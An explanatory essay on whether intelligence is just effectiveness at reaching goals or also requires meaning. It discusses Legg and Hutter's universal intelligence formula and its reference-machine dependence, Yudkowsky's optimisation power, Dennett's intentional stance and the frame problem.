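# Is intelligence only effectiveness at planning, reasoning and problem solving, or must it include meaning?

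## What the question asks

People ascribe intelligence to each other, to animals and to machines, but they have never agreed on how to define it. Many researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) judge it by results, and call a system intelligent to the degree that it reaches goals. Critics, many of them philosophers, object that this leaves out meaning. Depending on the critic, an intelligent being must understand what its thoughts are about, care how things turn out, or be able to ask whether its goals are worth pursuing. Some critics add that meaning and results can't be separated.

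The chess match between Garry Kasparov and IBM's computer Deep Blue in May 1997 illustrates the disagreement. Kasparov, the world champion, had never lost an official match. The magazine *Distillations* describes him in the sixth and last game, sighing with his head in his hands, across the board from a software engineer who only moved the pieces. Kasparov lost, and the defeat devastated him, as the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden recalled in an essay that *Three rules for any article on AI* (2018) quotes. Boden was contrasting him with machines. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, felt no satisfaction, and the chess program Stockfish 8 felt no humiliation when AlphaZero beat it decisively a year later.

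Both sides can agree that Deep Blue is unintelligent. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, said so days after the match, even though he was defending AI. He thought its abilities were too narrow, since it could not recognise a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won. He rejected the more popular reason, that Deep Blue searches "blindly" through positions without understanding them. He argued that whatever a grandmaster's brain does would look equally blind if someone wrote it out step by step.

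Suppose a program wins every game it is given, including new ones, and also drafts contracts, diagnoses engine faults and plans a hospital's supplies better than any person. Nothing matters to it, and it is no better off for winning than for losing. Someone who defines intelligence by results would have to call the program intelligent. Someone who thinks intelligence requires meaning would say either that the program still lacks something or that nobody could ever build it.

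### The two views

An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, a rat or a program. Its environment is whatever it acts on and receives information from. For a chess program, this is the board and the opponent. A goal is an outcome that the agent's actions aim at, or that somebody has set for it.

On the effectiveness view, intelligence is success at reaching goals, whatever they are, through planning, reasoning and problem solving. Its core is consequence-tracking, which means predicting what actions lead to and choosing by those predictions. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, is a standard version, and *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* describes it as fairly mainstream. One attraction of the view is that it puts people, animals and machines on one scale. Western University's *Is Generative Artificial Intelligence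 Intelligent?* recommends a deliberately deflationary definition for this reason, since it drops the "social and psychological baggage" of the word. Another attraction is that researchers can leave consciousness aside. Choi (2026) does this explicitly in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, and holds that in practice intelligence is what gets tasks done correctly. McDermott wrote that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies because it does not flap its wings.

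The best-known slogan of the meaning view comes from the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". Rousse (2026) quotes it in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*. Defenders of this view can still grant, as Rousse does in a July 2026 post, *AI's Indifferent Intelligence*, that current systems accomplish astonishing things. He writes that these systems answer "How?" with great power but remain impervious to "Why?", whereas what people care about grounds and directs human intelligence. On this view, a definition that mentions only success describes one product of intelligence and omits its source. *What is AI, what is it not, how we use it in physics* (2025) presents Legg and Hutter's definition alongside a related complaint, that a system may seem intelligent without understanding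 anything.

### Content, stake and judgement of ends

"Understanding", "caring" and "asking why" are not the same thing, and the word "meaning" covers all of them.

Content is what a state or symbol is about. The word "queen" in a chess report is about a piece, and a blue line on a map is about a river. Philosophers call this aboutness intentionality. Much of the debate about language models concerns only content. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that a model's words lack meaning because the model cannot have the intentions, even implicit ones, that let speakers refer to things. Opponents of this view include "pure" externalists, who hold that causal relations to the outside world determine what a word refers to, without intentions.

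A system has a stake when something matters to the system itself, so that it can fare well or badly. In *The Margaret Boden Lecture 2018*, Boden (2018) tied having a stake to having needs. She argued that people accept goals only in relation to their needs, and that computers have no needs and so "no real goals either". By contrast, *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that some language models that programmers have equipped to observe, remember and plan already have wellbeing, whether or not they are conscious.

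Judgement of ends is working out which goals are worth having. A chemist exercises it when she leaves a well-paid job because she concludes that the product harms people. In *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, Haugeland told Pagondiotis that this capacity is telling the difference between what one is told to do and what one ought to do. He was confident that computers cannot do this.

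Something can have meaning in one of these senses without having it in all of them. A road map has content but no stake in anything. A newborn has a stake, since cold and hunger are bad for it, long before it can weigh one way of life against another. Adults can also care intensely about ends they have judged badly or never judged. Rousse stresses that care in his sense is morally neutral, and that drug cartels care about their operations just as much as Médecins Sans Frontières does. It is less clear that anything could judge ends without having a stake of its own. Boden thought nothing could, or at least that decisions about things that matter require human judgement. Writers often fail to separate these senses. For example, Rousse's post describes AI as indifferent to what it is doing and to whether any of it is worth doing. The first indifference concerns stake, and the second mostly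 concerns judgement of ends.

### Three claims about meaning

The definitional claim is that meaning is part of what the word "intelligence" means. *Systems Explaining Systems* (2026) defines intelligence as a capacity to form and use connections between signals, actions and internal states, and makes "meaning assignment" one of its pillars. In the paper's account, a signal's meaning to an organism reflects how the signal relates to the organism's needs and wellbeing. That sounds like stake, but the paper also uses "meaning" and "information" largely interchangeably, which is closer to content. The philosopher John Searle is a clearer example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he held that computers manipulate strings of symbols by rule without understanding what the symbols mean. On Haugeland's reading, Searle's point is that language-processing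 programs would have had no real intelligence even if they had worked beautifully.

The dependence claim predicts that no system can be effective across open-ended situations without meaning. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) reports an argument of this kind from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, who cites patients with prefrontal brain damage. On his account, nothing matters to them, so they deliberate endlessly. If that explanation is right, a program with no stake in the outcome should eventually stall in the same way. But the paper concedes that a machine can simulate the function of emotion, which is to cut a search short, without its substance. This concession weakens the dependence claim, and the remaining difference between systems that care and systems that calculate looks more like support for the definitional claim. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) takes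 a middle position, arguing that goal-driven action requires ordering situations as good or bad for a given goal, but that survival is just one difficult goal and a complex enough goal in a digital environment could take its place.

According to the measurement claim, nobody can measure effectiveness until someone settles what counts as success and how much each task matters. Suppose program A wins 90% of its chess games and diagnoses 60% of patients correctly, while program B wins 60% of its games and diagnoses 90% of patients correctly. With equal weights, both average 75%. If diagnosis counts double, B leads by 80% to 70%. No further fact about the programs determines which weighting to use. The choice of goal raises the same difficulty. The post *measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* points out that it would be silly to call a machine stupid for making few staples when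 it puts all its effort into making paperclips.

One can accept the measurement claim and reject the other two. An engineer who scores household robots must decide how many broken plates cancel out a dinner served on time, so her test depends on what matters to her. She may still think that a robot could run any household perfectly even if nothing mattered to it, and that it would be right to call that robot "intelligent".

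Other combinations are just as consistent. Searle accepts the definitional claim but, at least for argument's sake, denies the dependence claim, since he supposes perfect performance and still finds no understanding. One could also accept the dependence claim and deny the definitional one. Stake might turn out to be indispensable to problem solving without being part of what "intelligence" means, just as running a marathon requires oxygen but "marathon" does not mean breathing. A biologist could accept both claims and reject the measurement claim, on the ground that survival already determines what counts as success for an organism, so nobody has to decide it.

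Entanglement, the view that meaning and effectiveness cannot be separated, rests on the dependence claim, the measurement claim or both. The answer also depends on the sense of "meaning". Choi holds that wherever someone can specify correct outputs for a domain, such as arithmetic, meaning over that domain is just the selection and ordering of functions that yields them. On this view, any system that performs correctly has content, so a sort of dependence claim is trivially true of content, but nothing follows about stake.

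### The evaluator's standard and the system's own stake

The engineer judges the robots by a standard, which may require that something matters to the engineer but not to the robots. This difference is overlooked in the usual argument that a machine to which nothing matters has no intelligence. The argument is that calling an action successful applies a standard, that standards express what matters to somebody, and that intelligence therefore presupposes that something matters. At most, this shows that something matters to the person who applies the standard, whereas the conclusion requires that something must matter to the machine. An exam script earns 90 marks only because an examiner decided what to reward, and nobody infers that the script has an interest in its mark. Similarly, Deep Blue's victory mattered to IBM rather than to the machine, since IBM, according to Distillations, wanted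 publicity to sell more computers.

The slip is easy to make with the formal definitions because they describe goals in terms that fit either reading. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the agent's goal is to maximise the reward it receives, and the environment defines that goal by fixing when rewards arrive, so the standard comes from outside the agent. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) objects that an environment does not really "give" rewards. Some states are more favourable than others relative to the agent's goals, so the definition must presume that the agent already has a goal. This does not settle whether the agent has a goal in Boden's sense. According to Matuschak's *Rich Sutton*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in holding that having a goal lies in the relationship between a system and an observer who finds it useful to understand the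 system that way. An evaluator can score a system against a goal of that sort, but having such a goal does not give the system anything to lose.

People also make the opposite mistake of assuming that a program wants something because it minimises a number. In *What is Intelligence?*, Fyshe (2025) considers whether every trained system has a goal, since training works to reduce its error. She notices that this would include simple regression models, which are formulas fitted to data, and she hesitates. If such a formula predicts house prices, the goal of predicting them accurately belongs to the engineer who chose the error measure.

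A similar distinction applies to content. Haugeland called intentionality "derivative" when it comes from something else that already has it, as the intentionality of marks on a map comes from readers, and "original" when it does not. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) uses "derived" and "intrinsic" for much the same contrast. Searle, as quoted by Preston, went further and held that something is a symbol only relative to an observer, user or agent who interprets it.

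The meaning view may still be right. A defender can add the missing premise, that a system counts as intelligent only if the standard it is judged by is its own. Haugeland argued for something like this premise. He told Pagondiotis that nothing can be about a thing unless there is a difference between getting it right and getting it wrong that depends on the thing itself. In science, he argued, that difference survives only because researchers give a damn when theory and observation conflict. His argument that having content requires having a stake in getting things right deserves an answer on its merits, but the fact that evaluators need standards does not support it.

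### What can count as evidence about a definition

In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) follows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap in asking whether a proposed definition is satisfactory, and more so than its rivals, rather than whether it is true. Several kinds of evidence can still help answer that question, each in a different way.

Reports of how people use the word "intelligence" can justify rejecting a definition that strays too far from that usage. Chen gives the example of defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres, which is exact, simple and easy to test but plainly about something else. Usage bears most directly on the definitional claim, and it cannot show what problem solving requires.

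Counterexamples can show that a proposed condition for intelligence is not enough, or not necessary. Fyshe argues that memory is not enough, because Wikipedia stores a huge amount of information and nobody would call it intelligent. Learning and generalising to new data are not enough either, because regression models do both, so she adds the ability to adapt to new tasks. Counterexamples work only when people agree about them, and people disagree about whether a program that wins everything is intelligent if nothing matters to it.

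Choi proves that a finite rulebook able to answer every arithmetic question in Chinese must contain an algorithm, because a table of answers to infinitely many questions would need infinitely many entries. A table would be impractical even if conversations were limited to 100 words. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>400</sup>, possible strings of that length, while the observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. The proof shows what a system needs in order to answer the questions. It cannot establish that a system which generalises in this way "knows" arithmetic, because that is Choi's definition of knowing.

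Findings about which abilities can exist without others, in patients, experiments or machines, bear on the dependence claim. A single system that solved problems across open-ended situations while having no stake would refute the claim for stake. Cases where concern and competence fail together are weaker evidence for the claim than such a system would be against it, because one injury can damage two separate abilities, and what holds for human brains need not hold for other designs. Searle could accept any such result without changing his mind, because he never predicted that the machine would fail.

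## Definitions by effectiveness and what they take as given

### The main definitions

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name in the 1950s, defined intelligence in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" excludes everything else that helps someone reach a goal. If two climbers have equally good judgement but one reaches a higher summit because she has stronger lungs, she is not more intelligent under this definition.

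McCarthy wrote that there was no solid definition of intelligence that didn't rely on comparison to human beings, because nobody could yet characterise in general which computational procedures people want to call intelligent. He also thought that "Is this machine intelligent?" has no yes-or-no answer, since intelligence involves many mechanisms and programs have only some of them. He discussed MYCIN, a 1974 program that diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood. Within its limits it did better than medical students and practising doctors, but it had no concept of a patient, a hospital, recovery or death. People who used such programs had to supply the common sense themselves.

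Richard Sutton adopted this definition and returned to it in a 2020 paper, summarised in the notes *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*. In a conversation on AIhub, he added that a modern way to express a goal is as reward, a number that the agent tries to make as large as possible. Anything with a general computational ability to maximise reward would then be intelligent "almost by definition".

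In *Universal Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter started from psychology, collecting ten definitions of human intelligence and looking for common features. The definitions describe an individual who interacts with an outside environment, succeeds at some objective, and adapts to situations that nobody could have fully anticipated. From these features they derived their own definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The definition omits reasoning, planning and abstraction because Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of such capacities, and a machine might produce the same effect with capacities that humans lack.

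In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, described an intelligent agent as something that steers the world towards outcomes it prefers. He proposed measuring how small that set of outcomes is compared with all possible outcomes, and called this quantity optimisation power. He did not equate it with intelligence. Intelligence, he wrote, is "efficient cross-domain optimization", so it also depends on how many kinds of problem an agent can handle and the resources it uses to do so.

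*playing taboo with intelligence* gives the reason for including efficiency. If Bill Gates gave someone ten billion dollars, that person could achieve many more goals in many more environments without becoming any cleverer. Dividing what an agent achieves by the resources it uses removes this effect. Legg and Hutter rejected such corrections. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain is smaller.

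In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide the work of intelligence into predicting the world and steering it. Matthan (2025), in *Humans risk becoming tools in the hands of AI systems*, explains prediction as correctly guessing what will happen, such as tomorrow's sunrise, and steering as taking the actions that lead to a chosen outcome. Nick Bostrom similarly defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning.

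Predictions can be scored exactly, and the book's online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, favours using the logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to what actually happened. If the true chance of rain is 70%, a forecaster who reports 70% will average about −0.88 with base-2 logarithms, while one who exaggerates to 90% will average about −1.10, so the accurate report scores higher. Steering can be scored only after someone specifies the outcome to steer towards. The book's definition of intelligence covers how well a system steers and leaves open where it steers to, so the conclusion that superhuman AI would kill everyone needs further premises. This counts against the complaint in Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* that the book builds its conclusion into its definition.

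In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defined intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skill. He complained that AI researchers, lacking an explicit definition, had relied on implicit ones for decades, and he cited their fascination with beating humans at board games and video games. A developer can bring a system to almost any level of skill at one game by giving it enough built-in knowledge or practice data. Chollet therefore relates the skill a system gains over a range of tasks to its initial knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks go beyond that experience. Suppose two programs with the same built-in knowledge reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after 100 practice games and the other after ten million. By Chollet's definition, the first is more intelligent. He published the definition together with a set of puzzles that became the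 ARC-AGI benchmark.

*A Theory of Intelligences* (Hochberg, 2024) splits goal achievement into solving, which reduces uncertainty about one element of a task, and planning, which divides a complex goal into a sequence of subgoals. Good solving can be enough to achieve some goals, but planning is never enough without solving. The goals may come from necessity, such as the need to survive, or the system may define them itself.

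### Why these definitions leave out understanding and experience

None of these definitions mentions understanding or conscious experience. Legg and Hutter defend the omission most fully, because critics raised John Searle's argument that a program could behave perfectly and understand nothing, and Ned Block's similar argument about a machine that looks up all its answers in a gigantic table. They reply that if understanding affects how well an agent performs in some well-defined situation, their measure already counts it, since it covers performance in all such situations. If understanding has no measurable effect, they argue, it has no practical importance, and they do not see how anyone would define it. They say the same about consciousness, emotion and free will, without denying that these things exist. They write that their aim is to build powerful and flexible machines.

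The textbook section *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, which shares its title with McCarthy's article, takes the same view in general terms. It judges agents solely by how they act, and considers agents equally good if they have the same effect in the world.

McCarthy's reasons were slightly different. He wrote that most work in AI studies the problems that the world presents to intelligence, so researchers are free to use methods that nobody has observed in people. But he still thought understanding mattered. In his view, chess programs substitute large amounts of computation for understanding, and whenever a computer needs a great deal of computation to match a person, its designers have failed to understand the mechanisms that would do the job efficiently. On this account, an engineer could measure a lack of understanding as wasted computation, even though the definition does not mention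 understanding.

Legg and Hutter's dilemma works well against someone who holds the dependence claim. If that claim is true, a system with a very high score must have meaning, so the definition picks out the right systems without mentioning meaning. Against someone who holds the definitional claim, the dilemma mainly states Legg and Hutter's purpose. Searle wanted to know whether the machine understands. An engineer who replies that she does not need to know has not answered his question, although she may have good reasons to prefer her own.

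Another problem with defining intelligence by its results, raised by a commenter in the forum discussion *Intelligence measures an agent’s ability to achieve goals in a wide range*, is that this makes intelligence good for an agent's goals by definition. If extra memory made an agent do worse across all environments, the definition would imply that the memory had made it less intelligent. Nobody could then discover that intelligence sometimes gets in the way of success.

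### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter turned their informal definition into an equation:

Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ)

The letter π (pi) stands for the agent's policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action based on all the agent's past observations, actions and rewards. The letter μ (mu) stands for an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. Legg and Hutter include every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. The sign Σ means adding up the terms for all these environments, and Υ (upsilon) is the agent's final score.

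In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins. With fair coins, a player who always guesses one head is right half the time, and a player who always guesses two heads is right a quarter of the time. If a correct guess earns 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, the available rewards add up to 1. V is then 0.5 for the first player and 0.25 for the second. If the coins are biased, an agent that notices the bias can change its guess, which neither of these players would do.

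K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment to a chosen reference machine. The machine must be universal, meaning it can run any program that any other computer can, and one can think of it as a programming language. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop prints it. Most irregular strings of that length have a high K because no program much shorter than the string can produce them. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight in the formula, so a K of 2 gives a weight of 1/4 and a K of 3 gives 1/8.

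Some environments must be weighted more than others, because there are infinitely many of them and the total must stay finite. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but gives 58 as the fifth. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so they already reward people for using Occam's razor.

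An agent that reasons well can still lose. In one example, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks a player "Yes or no?" The player gets the note for each "Yes", but at the thirteenth "Yes" the man pulls out a gun and shoots the player. A dim player who missed the pattern might answer "No" and survive. Giving simpler games more weight favours the player who saw the pattern, because a game with a trap in round thirteen generally takes longer to describe than the same game without one.

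The formula gives a low score to Deep Blue, which plays superb chess but fails at nearly everything else. A very basic learning program scores higher. It keeps a table of which actions have brought reward after which observations, and it picks the action that looks best 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined, has the highest score. It considers every computable environment it might be in and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer could run AIXI or calculate K in general, so the formula defines intelligence without giving a usable test for it.

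### Changing the reference machine

Two environments, A and B, are enough to show how the choice of reference machine affects scores. Policy p scores 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B, while policy q scores 0.2 in A and 0.9 in B. Suppose that on one reference machine the shortest program for A is 2 bits long and the shortest program for B is 5 bits long. The weights are then 1/4 and 1/32, so p gets 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.03125, or about 0.228, and q gets about 0.078. If the two lengths are swapped on another machine, q scores higher than p.

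| Policy | Score in A | Score in B | Υ when K is 2 for A and 5 for B | Υ when K is 5 for A and 2 for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.228 | 0.053 |
| q | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.078 | 0.231 |

The ranking reverses, although both policies behave as before. A much smaller change would also reverse it, since q leads slightly if A and B have equally long programs, but p leads if A's program is one bit shorter than B's.

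Such changes are possible because a language can have a short command for almost anything. Chess, for example, is a very simple environment in a language with a built-in instruction for it. Changing the language can change K by no more than a fixed number of bits, because any universal machine can imitate any other by using a translation program. A fixed number of bits hardly matters when measuring the complexity of a very long string, but the formula uses K as an exponent, so a difference of 10 bits multiplies or divides an environment's weight by 1,024.

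Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the reference machine. They expected switching between simple machines to have only a minor effect for highly intelligent agents, but admitted that nobody had found an elegant solution. This dependence on the reference machine is in tension with their claim, in the same paper, that universal intelligence "does not depend on any subjective criteria".

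Bill Hibbard showed in *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2009) that the measure can be unbiased only if one restricts which universal machines may serve as the reference. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter himself proved that any policy a computer can follow, even repeating one action for ever, can be made to score arbitrarily close to the maximum by choosing a suitable universal machine. They also proved that an AIXI agent that is optimal by the standards of one machine can score close to the minimum by the standards of another.

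Leike and Hutter chose a machine that gives nearly all the weight to one environment, in which the agent does well as long as it follows the favoured policy but never receives any reward again after its first departure. They concluded that the measure is entirely subjective and that AIXI is optimal only relative to a choice of machine. Their theorem shows that requiring a machine to be universal does not exclude perverse machines, so anyone who wants to exclude them needs some further reason. It does not show that switching between the machines researchers would naturally choose makes much difference to which agents count as intelligent.

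Critics have also invoked the "no free lunch" theorems against Legg and Hutter. David Wolpert and William Macready proved the best-known version in 1997. It concerns procedures that search for good values of a function by testing one point after another, never testing the same point twice. Each function assigns every point in a finite set a value from another finite set. Any two search procedures perform equally well after the same number of tests when their performance is averaged over all such functions, with each function counted equally.

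For example, suppose there are two boxes, and each either contains a coin or is empty, so there are four possible arrangements. Opening the left box first finds a coin on the first attempt in two of the four, and so does opening the right box first. If all four arrangements count equally, no rule for choosing boxes can do better.

Legg and Hutter reply, correctly, that the theorem does not apply to their measure, because they do not weight environments equally. Hibbard proved a no-free-lunch result for a version of the measure that he had adapted to finite-state machines, which are simple computers with a fixed number of internal states, but this result applies only to that version. The theorems establish that no agent has an advantage when all problems are weighted equally. An agent's advantage depends on how well its methods match the problems that carry the most weight, and in Legg and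 Hutter's measure the reference machine helps determine which problems those are.

### Ranking outcomes

Yudkowsky's optimisation power avoids reference machines but needs a ranking of outcomes. To calculate it, one divides the number of possible outcomes by the number that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved, and takes the base-2 logarithm of the result. If the agent achieves the single best of 1,024 equally likely outcomes, it has exerted 10 bits of optimisation power. If the ranking is reversed, the same outcome becomes the worst, so all 1,024 outcomes are at least as good and the agent has exerted 0 bits.

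Treating outcomes as equally likely is a further assumption. The general set-up in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of several such proposals, includes a default distribution, which describes what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. If the best outcome would have happened about half the time anyway, achieving it is worth 1 bit instead of 10. Yudkowsky used this dependence on a baseline to explain why many people in 2008 said that machines were not intelligent at all. He suggested that people take for granted any solution that seems obvious to a human and count only what exceeds that level, so a program that finds solutions far better than chance can look stupid to them.

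The ranking does not include how much better one outcome is than another. Yudkowsky imagines a single switch that will determine whether the world survives. If both positions were equally likely, someone who sets it correctly exerts 1 bit of optimisation power, the same as someone who gets the preferred one of two jams at breakfast. Capturing the difference requires a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. Yudkowsky notes that one could also use such a function to assess how well optimised a plan is.

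The other definitions depend on similar choices. Chollet's full formula weights each task by the subjective value of reaching the required skill at it, and someone must also decide which tasks to include. His stated target, human-like general intelligence, was a reasonable choice. Scores for prediction depend least on such choices, since what happened is not a matter of preference. But someone must still decide how much each kind of prediction counts, just as someone must weigh chess against diagnosis.

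### When a system has a goal

Every definition that refers to goals assumes we can tell whether a system has any. According to Matuschak, Sutton noticed this gap in McCarthy's definition and asked whether a thermostat is trying to achieve a goal. He thought the answer depends on what someone needs to understand. A resident does best to think of the thermostat as trying to keep the rooms at a certain temperature, while a technician repairing it does better to think about its mechanism. Sutton calls a system goal-seeking if it is more useful to understand it by its outcomes than by its mechanisms.

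Dennett, whom Sutton follows here, called this way of understanding things the intentional stance. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes his explanation of how to adopt it. One decides to treat an object as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on them. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett applies this to the thermostat. On this reading, it sensed at noon that the room was colder than 65 degrees, wanted it to be 65, and closed its switch in the belief that this would warm the room. Dennett sets aside whether the object really has these beliefs. Stephen Stich, in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), notes that, as a result, any object counts as an intentional system if people can usefully predict its behaviour in this way.

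This seems to count too many things as intentional systems. Dennett's own test case was a lectern, which one could describe as strongly wanting to stay exactly where it is. He thought the stance was obviously unjustified here, because the supposed desire doesn't help people predict anything new. The blog post *The Intentional Stance* (2014) replies that Dennett is inconsistent in holding both that an intentional system is just something people can successfully treat as one and that objective constraints determine when they are justified in doing so.

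The two ideas are compatible, though. Whether a shelf is within reach depends on who is reaching for it, but for any given person there is a fact of the matter. Yudkowsky proposes that whether it is worth ascribing a goal to a system is a fact of this kind. It is worth doing if saying what the system wants and how capable it is shortens the overall description of what it does, and if no better description leaves goals out. A coin that always lands heads fails this test, because "it always wants to land heads" adds nothing to "it always lands heads".

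Bennett's condition is that a goal must unite behaviour that no single mechanism unites. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many sights and smells, and it is not credible that physiology alone would reveal anything that unites these episodes and sets them apart from the rest of its behaviour. Describing them all as food-seeking therefore gives people information that a mechanical description would miss. A simple thermostat does not meet the condition because one mechanism explains everything it does.

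Goals in this sense still depend on the observer. Yudkowsky points out that a powerful enough mind might not need to ascribe goals to people, because it could predict their brains like the moving parts of a machine. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) aims to express the same idea mathematically, in a framework that describes one system both by its mechanism and by its beliefs and goals. It treats the intentional stance as "an optional perspective" that an observer can take, rather than an inherent property of the system.

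Having a goal of this kind is different from having a stake. If an observer learned to predict a newborn's every movement from her physiology, the observer would no longer need to describe her as wanting warmth, but the cold would be just as bad for her.

### From the evaluator's choice to the agent's stake

Both measures support the measurement claim. Leike and Hutter have proved that the ranking of agents under Legg and Hutter's measure depends on a choice that the definition leaves open. No proof is needed for optimisation power, because a ranking of outcomes is one of the inputs to the calculation.

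The person doing the scoring chooses the weights, so the score's dependence on that choice does not show that the agent needs a stake in the outcome. When the reference machine changed, q overtook p although neither policy had changed. A policy also gets the same score whether a spreadsheet or a frightened animal carries it out.

A defender of the meaning view might look for support in Legg and Hutter's concession that reward is, strictly speaking, an interpretation of the state of the environment. The universe, they write, contains no notion of reward for particular agents. In humans this interpretation happens internally, as when touching something hot causes pain. Legg and Hutter could not simply move rewards inside the agent and let the agent control them, because a perfect agent would then always give itself the maximum reward. They suggest instead that a more accurate framework would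 have three parts: an agent, an environment and a separate goal system that interprets events and gives out rewards.

This goal system looks like a place where a stake could fit. In humans, pain and pleasure may fill that role, but the mathematics would work equally well with a few lines of code that count points. The formula cannot settle the dependence claim, which concerns whether an agent with only a points counter could cope with open-ended situations.

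Measures of effectiveness can be useful even though they are relative. Statisticians can't say how much prices have risen until they have chosen a basket of goods and given each item a weight, and the result may differ between pensioners and students. Inflation figures are still useful, but statisticians should state clearly what is in the basket.

Intelligence tests can work in the same way. *Universal Intelligence* describes the C-Test, which José Hernández-Orallo developed from ideas similar to Legg and Hutter's. Test-takers see a sequence such as a, d, g, j and give the next letter. The difficulty of each sequence is graded with a computable variant of K. Each sequence has one pattern that is much simpler than any alternative, so the answers depend less on the choice of reference machine. Researchers have tried the test on people, and Legg and Hutter call the results intuitively reasonable.

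Some comparisons do not depend on weights. A policy that scored 0.95 in both A and B would beat p and q on every reference machine. But such comparisons are impossible across all computable environments. Leike and Hutter proved that no policy, however foolish, has a rival that does at least as well in all of these environments and better in some, because for any policy there are environments that reward exactly what it does and punish anything else. The comparisons become possible again over a narrower range, such as the supply problems that hospitals actually have. If one program does better than another on every problem in that range, a hospital can prefer it without deciding how much each problem matters.

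## The argument that solving problems depends on something mattering

A hospital can compare how well two programs solve its supply problems because its staff have already decided what counts as a supply problem. In much of life, nobody has defined the problems in advance. Some philosophers, biologists and cognitive scientists have argued that a system to which nothing matters could not solve problems in those situations, because it could not tell which facts to consider. If they are right, solving such problems depends on something mattering to the system, whatever the word "intelligence" means.

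### The argument in five steps

Different authors stress different parts of the argument. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. A real situation comes with no complete list of the facts that might bear on it or of the actions someone might take.
2. No planner could check every fact and every action, however fast it worked.
3. Something must therefore select what is relevant before planning starts.
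4. Selecting requires a standard by which some facts count as relevant and others do not.
5. That standard comes from what matters to the system itself.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who began criticising AI research in the 1960s, used the example of betting on a horse race. A bettor normally looks at the horse's age, its past results, the jockey and the competition. In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), Dreyfus granted that a computer given only these facts might do better than the average bettor. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner. Nobody could list every such possibility in advance, but Dreyfus thought people can see that such a fact is relevant when they come across it.

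Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, defend nearly the whole argument. They contrast "small worlds", in which fixed rules define every problem, with the "large world" that organisms live in. In a large world, they argue, no formula could pick out the relevant facts. There are indefinitely many possible facts, perhaps infinitely many, because one can always divide a situation more finely. Relevant facts also share no property that makes them relevant. Goldenrod and a quarrel, for instance, have nothing in common except that either might decide who wins a race. A program that treats choosing what to consider as another search problem must first decide where to search, which is a problem of the same kind, and so on without end.

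### The frame problem

Programmers first encountered a version of this difficulty in formal logic. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to describe actions so that a program could reason about them, and found that they also had to describe what each action leaves unchanged. Suppose a robot paints a block red. The program can't conclude that the block is still on the table unless another sentence states that painting doesn't move things. With 20 kinds of action and 50 properties, a programmer might have to write nearly 1,000 such sentences. This was the original frame problem. Logicians, including Murray Shanahan, later found compact ways to state that things stay as they are unless an action changes them.

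Philosophers took over the name "frame problem" for the broader problem of working out what is relevant, which Daniel Dennett illustrated in 1984 with a story about robots. A robot has to rescue its spare battery from a room that contains a time bomb. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon, and the robot pulls the wagon out without realising that the bomb will come too. The designers build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its plans. Its bomb explodes just after it has proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. A third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but its bomb explodes while it is still adding thousands of items to its list of things to ignore.

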